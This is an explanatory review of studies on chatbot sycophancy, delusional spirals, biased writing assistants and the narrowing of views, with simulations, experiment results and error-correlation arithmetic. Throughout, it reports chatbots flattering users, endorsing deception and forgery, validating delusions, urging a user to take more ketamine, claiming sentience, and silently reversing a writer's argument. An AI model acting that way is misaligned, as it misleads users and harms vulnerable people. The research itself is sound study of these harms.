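A user who is 50% confident in a falsehood has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence for the falsehood would turn up with probability 3/5 if the falsehood were true and 2/5 if it weren't, so each confirming item multiplies the odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each opposing item divides them by 1.5. The 99% threshold corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. A net eleven weak confirmations bring the odds to 1.5^11 ≈ 86, or 98.9%, and a twelfth brings them to 1.5^12 ≈ 130, or 99.2%, which passes the threshold.

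With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. The evidence favours the truth by three to two, so the chance that misleading items ever outnumber accurate ones by twelve is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of the simulated users reach the threshold, because their beliefs follow whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. The share rises with the sycophancy rate, π, and even a rate of 10% caused more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also caused some spirals, but fewer than one that invented what the user wanted to hear.

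### Selected facts and warned users

Making the chatbot stick to true facts reduced the number of spirals in the simulation but didn't eliminate them. If the user voices the false opinion, a truthful sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for it whenever at least one of the two pieces supports it, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would support the falsehood only 40% of the time. If the user voices the true opinion, the sycophantic chatbot supports the falsehood only when both pieces do, which happens 16% of the time.

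When the user's belief in the falsehood is q, a chatbot that always selects facts this way therefore supports the falsehood in

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

of rounds. At q = 50% this comes to 40%, so most users head towards the truth. Above about 71% it passes one half, and the selected facts tend to push the user further into error. Three more unlucky items than lucky ones are enough to get there from 50%, since 1.5³ = 3.4, which corresponds to a belief of 77%. Every fact the user hears is true, but the user treats them as a fair sample.

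Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. These users estimated the sycophancy rate during the conversation and discounted the chatbot's claims accordingly. They spiralled much less often, but at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At those rates, users could mistake flattering answers for honest evidence, while at higher rates they detected the sycophancy. Warned users spiralled more often with a chatbot that selected which true facts to present than with one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

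The remaining risk to these ideal users is small. Someone who reasons perfectly and understands how the chatbot works should be wrong only about once in a hundred times when they are 99% sure. At most about 1% of warned users can reach the threshold for a false belief, averaged over all the sycophancy rates those users consider possible. Real people will find it much harder to judge how much to discount each answer. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose transcripts show that they came to suspect sycophancy but continued to spiral.

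The simulation shows that agreement alone can make this kind of reasoner certain of a falsehood. It can't show whether people update their beliefs this way or how often they spiral, and the researchers chose its numbers because they seemed plausible. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources, and counts all 100 answers as separate evidence. Chandra and colleagues argue that real people could resist no better than an ideal reasoner, but a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot, or one who asks a doctor, could easily resist better than the simulated user.

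### Personal conflicts and political opinions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models approve of things users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included deception and forging a signature. The article's headline figure is that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since humans sided with none of the 2,000 posters and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

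Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read the approving reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot approved were 1 point surer that they were right and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot disapproved. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no clear difference to these judgements, and neither did whether people thought a human had written it.

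None of the experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more self-critical. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so it is hard to say that the approving chatbot distorted anyone's beliefs. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distortion because people outside the experiment had already judged them, although those people were Reddit users with their own biases.

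People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Longer use may also change what people expect from each other. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic AI affected how people approached their closest relationships.

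On political issues, sycophantic chatbots can make people surer of what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some people talked to a chatbot told to validate their views, some to one told to question them, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions. Validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones had the opposite effect. People chose the validating chatbots more often and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

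In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Chandra and colleagues' simulation, in which selected facts were enough to mislead. The increase in certainty is better evidence of belief distortion than the change in opinion, because one-sided facts are a poor reason to be more confident. But the researchers had told these chatbots to be sycophantic, and ordinary chatbots had no detectable effect on attitudes.

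### When an agreeable chatbot moderates its users

The finding that ordinary chatbots had no effect comes from a summary of Rathje and colleagues' work in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). That paper also reports its own experiment, which is the strongest evidence against the usual worry. About 1,500 Americans were each given ten tasks from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided on their own, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

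The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

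The likely reason is that people learned something. More than a third of the considerations pointed the other way, and the chatbot also supplied useful facts. In the number game, by contrast, it gave people almost nothing except examples that fitted their guess. Sycophancy may therefore do most harm when a chatbot offers little besides agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular users of AI learn to discount its flattery, and those who used it at least weekly did converge more.

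Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the preferences that Cheng and Rathje found, because those experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with one that disagreed. People may like some validation without wanting more and more of it.

The tasks made it easier to change people's minds than many real conversations do. Someone who has just clicked a button to say they lean towards sharing money can give up that view more easily than a lifelong political belief. But some political experiments have also found no harm. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes British trials in which people researched political facts. Instructing the chatbot to be sycophantic made no detectable difference to what people came to believe.

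The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their political views but showed no sign of increasing it. In conversations with 1,968 people, GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their views on an issue such as housing or immigration, or talked about something non-political. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik put the drop in confidence at about 4 percentage points among the 1,293 people who took part in both waves, and it was still there 10 to 21 days later. They describe the asymmetry more cautiously, saying that weakening was more reliable than strengthening.

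This result is hard to reconcile with that of Rathje and colleagues, whose validating chatbots made people more certain. Participants who were already very confident could not have become much more so, which could hide a strengthening effect. GPT-4 is also older than the models Rathje and colleagues used, and it may have given weaker arguments. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a distortion, since it is an improvement for someone who was too sure to begin with.

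### Cases of delusional belief

These experiments lasted minutes, and most participants held ordinary opinions. The most serious reports involve weeks or months of conversation. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

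*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the evidence, describes a common pattern in reported cases of what the news often calls "AI psychosis". People first use a chatbot for practical tasks, then start asking it personal questions, and its agreement strengthens an unusual belief. The review notes that "AI psychosis" isn't a clinical diagnosis.

Doctors have begun to publish cases of people with delusions who used chatbots, but it is hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who spent more and more time with a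 chatbot while his treatment was failing. He already had a diagnosis of psychosis and believed that online media were sending him coded messages. A chatbot might have made either man worse, or his illness might have driven him to use it. A single case can't settle this because there is no comparison to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot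 claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

These percentages describe conversations that had gone badly wrong. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, we can't tell how much more sycophantic these conversations were than normal ones.

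Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people to test whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from either one more likely. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

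The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, whereas they raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. This timing doesn't prove causation, since something outside the conversation, such as worsening illness, could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. But it suggests that agreeing with the user is only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has endorsed a false belief, it tends to stay consistent with what it wrote earlier, even if the user voices the belief less often. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot endorses a delusion and whether it can recover afterward.

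## Suggested wording and the narrowing of views

Chatbots influence people mostly through the text people read, but a writing assistant can also influence them through the text they write. Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence while its author is still thinking. An author who accepts the suggestion may make a claim they would not have made alone.

### How a suggestion can change its author's mind

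*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment on whether such suggestions change opinions on a public issue. Earlier work had looked at restaurant and film reviews. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other. Participants could press Tab to accept a suggestion, or ignore it.

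On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19.

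Laziness explains only part of the effect on what people wrote. The assistant influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds the most, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. Most people didn't notice the bias. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion can make people stick to it. They asked afterward what people had thought before the task, and those answers also leaned in the direction of the assistant's bias, by 0.14 SD. People may have misremembered their old opinions, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

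Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant shifted from their earlier opinion toward the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions stayed the same.

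In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. The assistant's suggestions in favour of testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. This comparison helps to show whether the change is belief distortion. People may be right to change their minds when they meet a good argument, but the suggestions added no arguments to those in the list, so evidence can't easily justify the extra change. However, people may have paid more attention to suggestions that appeared in the middle of their own sentences than to a list they could skim.

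Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something can make people believe it. People may infer their opinion from what they have written, or adjust it to avoid contradicting themselves. The arguments they have just used may also come to mind more easily. About 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This fits the last explanation best, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

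In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Debriefing worked much better in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, where it rebutted the model's false claims one by one. A general warning may fail because people still don't know which of their thoughts to doubt.

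The researchers built these assistants to be one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. The experiments therefore show how a biased assistant can affect opinions, but not how biased ordinary assistants are. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so it is unclear whether the change lasts.

### Edits that change the meaning

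A model can also change what a text argues without changing its author's mind. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer, though the evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds.

The researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have a chatbot available. In the chatbot group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, and the other 27 or so, the heavy users, let the chatbot write much of it. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for the claim, arguing against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the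 essays written alone had been neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would have been about 68%.

The difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.017), but people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the comparison isn't randomised. People without a strong view on money and happiness may be more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let a chatbot write it. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. A neutral essay also doesn't show that the writer's own view had become neutral. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users said their essays were much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

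Abdulhai and colleagues' second test is stronger because it compares different revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made modest changes in different directions, while the models replaced far more of the vocabulary and shifted the essays in the same direction. On a measure of change in word frequencies, where zero means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which altered meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision.

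Some edits changed the argument as well as the vocabulary. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and made the conclusion more certain by removing "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they illustrate this with selected examples, which can't show how often it happens.

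### How readers see people who write with AI

If a model changes how an opinion sounds, readers may form a false belief about the person who holds it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 British writers and 10,017 readers in their main study. Each writer responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view.

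Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. Readers then rated both versions without knowing how each was written.

| How the AI-assisted version changed readers' ratings | Points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 |
| Writer seems more optimistic | +9.6 |
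| Clearer | +9.5 |
| Writer seems more confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion seems more extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer seems angrier | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated and had higher incomes. The changes were smaller when the model started from the writer's full paragraph than when it had only a rating or a list of reasons, but they didn't disappear.

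Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet many still chose the AI's version that made them seem so. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

This is good evidence that AI assistance changes readers' impressions of writers, but those impressions may not always become less accurate. The researchers compared the AI-assisted version with the writer's own paragraph, which can make people who struggle to write seem less sure than they are. Writers who seemed unusually unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6. For some people in the first group, the AI-assisted version may have been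 closer to how confident they actually were. The case for distortion is stronger for readers' impressions of the public as a whole. A reader who sees many such paragraphs could conclude that people hold more extreme opinions than they do, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

These results seem to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that AI makes essays more neutral. The results probably differ because the models had different information about the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues' writers always told the model something about their position, and the resulting text expressed it forcefully. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness hasn't given it a position, so the essay may present both sides.

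### Measuring homogenisation

A biased assistant that millions of people use could influence a whole population, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) points out. It could also cause homogenisation, a fall in the variety of views, ideas or wording across a group, which researchers measure in several ways.

The usual measure of spread for opinions on a numerical scale is the standard deviation. The average can move without opinions becoming more alike. If everyone becomes 5 points more favourable to fracking, the average shifts but people disagree as much as before. If everyone instead moves a tenth of the way toward the same position, the standard deviation falls by a tenth.

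When answers fall into categories, researchers can measure variety by counting how many people or models give the most common answer. If 90 out of 100 people name the same tree, their answers are less varied than if 30 do.

Longer texts are harder to compare. A common method uses a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and roughly 0 for unrelated ones. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of

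(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96,

where 5 is the length of each list. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. They respond to topic, format and style as well as ideas, which is the source of much of the dispute about whether models all give the same answers.

### Stories and styles that grow more alike

An early experiment found that AI helped individual writers but made their work slightly more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by people who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty than stories by people who worked alone. They also scored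 9.0% higher on usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher might want the story. The least creative writers gained the most.

Access to one AI-generated idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser note that similarity scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were about a tenth of that range. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but readers as a group get less variety.

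Models can also make people's style less distinctive. In *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward Western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave writing tasks to 118 people from India and the United States, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. Abdulhai and colleagues cite similar evidence of converging style from several groups, including Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026).

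In the study of British writers, people seemed more alike to readers when they wrote with AI assistance than when they used their own words, on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for instance, fell about 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5.

### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so switching between models may not help people escape this narrowing. The researchers took 100 requests based on what real users had asked chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.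 Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional chart and saw two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using answers the original researchers had shared. They first challenged the description of the metaphors, finding one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two main groups. A model labelled what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. In the shared set of 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver.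 Some answers offered several metaphors, so the categories overlap. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

This corrects the description but does little to ease the worry, since one idea that appears in nine answers out of ten leaves even less variety than two common ones. The correction may matter more for remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if models already produce rarer ideas, users or companies may be able to bring them out by changing the prompt.

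Their objection to the similarity scores is more important. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with the similarity of unrelated answers, but two answers to the same request will always be more alike than that, because they share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

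| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | above 0.8 | 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the real pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained under the stricter test.

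Neither team compared the models' answers with people's. A river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the hivemind is real. In one wording of their paper, more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues describe the two groups of metaphors as "visually prominent regions" and say that unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale.

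### Evidence that doesn't use similarity scores

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem with embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Across all models, 95% of the trees were oaks, 95% of the tools were hammers and 92% of the vegetables were carrots. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

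On average, the leading answer took 63% of the total. It would have taken 12% if the models had picked from all the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, so they weren't simply choosing common words. The one-word format didn't produce the most popular answers either, because models named the oak just as often when Parikh let them reply at length.

Parikh had data on what people say for 20 of the categories in this census, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. This is strong evidence that models can give less varied answers than people when naming an example of something. But someone who wants a tree for a crossword clue loses nothing if every model suggests an oak, and how models name trees may be a poor guide to how they discuss immigration.

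Comparing factual claims would be closer to what matters for knowledge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches. A narrower set can be an improvement if it leaves out false claims, as Peter and colleagues note about post-training in general, but it becomes a problem when well-supported alternatives also disappear.

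Some of the sameness probably begins in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on about 1,000 example answers, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Afterwards, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and didn't adopt the sandwich comparison. The researchers had to repeat the unusual metaphor five to seven times before the model learned it, but one extra example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common.

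Fortier and colleagues also report that most average similarities were above 0.7 after the first stage of post-training, but this is weak evidence because answers with different ideas already score about 0.7. The sandwich experiment avoids this weakness by counting metaphors. Parikh, too, found that this first stage made the largest difference to how closely each model matched the others. Together, the results suggest that early post-training brings out preferences that models picked up in pretraining, so adding a few unusual examples may not fix the problem.

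Prompts can partly help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. These figures exclude answers that the labelling model couldn't classify, which became more common with these prompts. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

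### Similar wording, similar ideas and similar beliefs

People can use the same phrase and mean different things by it, or share a belief and express it differently. Evidence that people use similar wording therefore doesn't show that they hold similar views.

The evidence that AI narrows what people write is strongest for wording. Models push people's essays toward a common vocabulary, and AI suggestions led Indian writers toward Western styles. The best evidence of narrowing in ideas comes from the models' own answers, which concentrate on a few options. For people's ideas, Doshi and Hauser found only a small increase in similarity, and their measure can't fully separate shared ideas from shared style.

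The co-writing experiments measured beliefs but mainly compared averages. They show that people who use the same biased assistant move toward its side, but not that those people disagree less with each other, since everyone might have moved by a similar amount.

The most direct evidence of converging beliefs is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together and also made their answers more accurate. Views can therefore converge because people have learned the same true things, which isn't distortion. The experiment measured the effect of one short conversation, so it can't show whether views narrow over years as people and models learn from each other.

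### Why shared mistakes are worse than separate ones

A group's knowledge can suffer when its members' views become more alike, even if each person reasons no worse than before. When people make separate mistakes, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Averaging works less well if they all picked up the same error from the same source.

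Suppose n people each estimate the percentage of a country's electricity that comes from wind. Their errors average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. To find the variance of their average, add up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n². The result simplifies to

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n.

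The second part shrinks as more people join, but the first part stays the same. When σ is 10 percentage points, n is 100 and errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 100 / 100 = 1. The typical error of the average is the square root of the variance, so it is 1 point. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the variance is 30 + 70 / 100 = 30.7, and the typical error is about 5.5 points.

| Typical error of the average (points) | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people |
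|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Correlation 0.05 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of three independent estimates (100 / 30.7 = 3.3), and adding thousands more people barely helps. Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the typical error of a 100-person average, compared with independent estimates.

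A model can also make each person more accurate, which may or may not make up for the shared errors. Suppose that 100 people with independent errors start using the same model. It reduces each person's typical error from 10 points to 5, but raises the correlation between their errors from zero to 0.3. The typical error of their average then rises from 1 point to 2.8. At that correlation, the model would have to bring each person's typical error below about 1.8 points for the average to improve.

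But people's estimates were never fully independent, because people read the same newspapers and textbooks. If the correlation was 0.2 before anyone used the model, the typical error of the average was already 4.6 points. A model that raised the correlation to 0.3 but reduced each person's typical error from 10 points to 8 would lower the typical error of the average slightly, to 4.4. The harm depends on how much the correlation rises and how much more accurate each person becomes. These values are illustrative, and the experiments on wording and stories don't provide real ones.

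The problem could arise in peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers. Journals and conferences ask for several reviews partly so that one person's mistake or preference doesn't decide the outcome. Abdulhai and colleagues report that an AI detector classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as written by language models. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as AI-written and one that wasn't. The AI-classed reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13, although the study's abstract calls the difference a full point. They also commented less often on a paper's clarity and more often on whether others could reproduce its results.

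Attention to reproducibility is welcome, and a mixture of human and AI reviews might catch more problems than either kind alone. But several reviewers of the same paper might use similar models and overlook the same flaw. An editor who saw them agree could then mistake the output of similar models for several independent opinions.

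## When people and models learn from each other

The errors that people pick up from a shared model could grow over time, because models also learn from people. Developers train new models on text from the web, and people now write some of that text with help from older models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) mentions a writer preparing an article on the best film of all time, which shows how the loop could work:

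1. The writer asks ChatGPT for candidates, and it lists the films it usually lists.
2. The writer publishes an article about those films, in their own words.
3. A later model learns from the article in training, or a chatbot finds it in a web search and uses it to answer someone's question.
4. The article counts as one more source in favour of the same films, so the new answers lean towards them more than before.

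An AI detector wouldn't flag this article, because a person wrote it. Writers also relied on the same few sources before chatbots existed, but models make it much cheaper to produce such articles.

Researchers have observed people taking wording and judgements from AI systems, and have shown that small models can get worse when trained on their own output. Nobody has traced a false belief from a chatbot to its users and then into the training of a later model. The evidence for that loop comes from mathematics, simulations and one ambiguous study of chatbot logs.

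The first link is easiest to see in scientific writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The analysis found that the use of hundreds of style words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that "underscore" stood out most among the words associated with language models in full papers. Like other evidence about wording, these counts don't show a change in beliefs.

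### People who took on a biased system's judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence that people adopt an AI system's errors. It reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

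Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65.3% of the time. A new group of 50 people first judged sets of faces on their own, with almost no bias (49.9%), and then worked alongside the classifier. They answered each set before they saw the classifier's answer, so they couldn't copy it. They still chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last block of trials.

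To compare this with human influence, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people who had seen the first group's answers. These people chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, so they passed on the bias without clearly increasing it. The researchers also misled some participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Partner | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
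|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No clear change |

Both the AI's answers and the AI label therefore contributed. When their partner disagreed, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew the partner was an AI, and 11% of the time if they knew it was a human.

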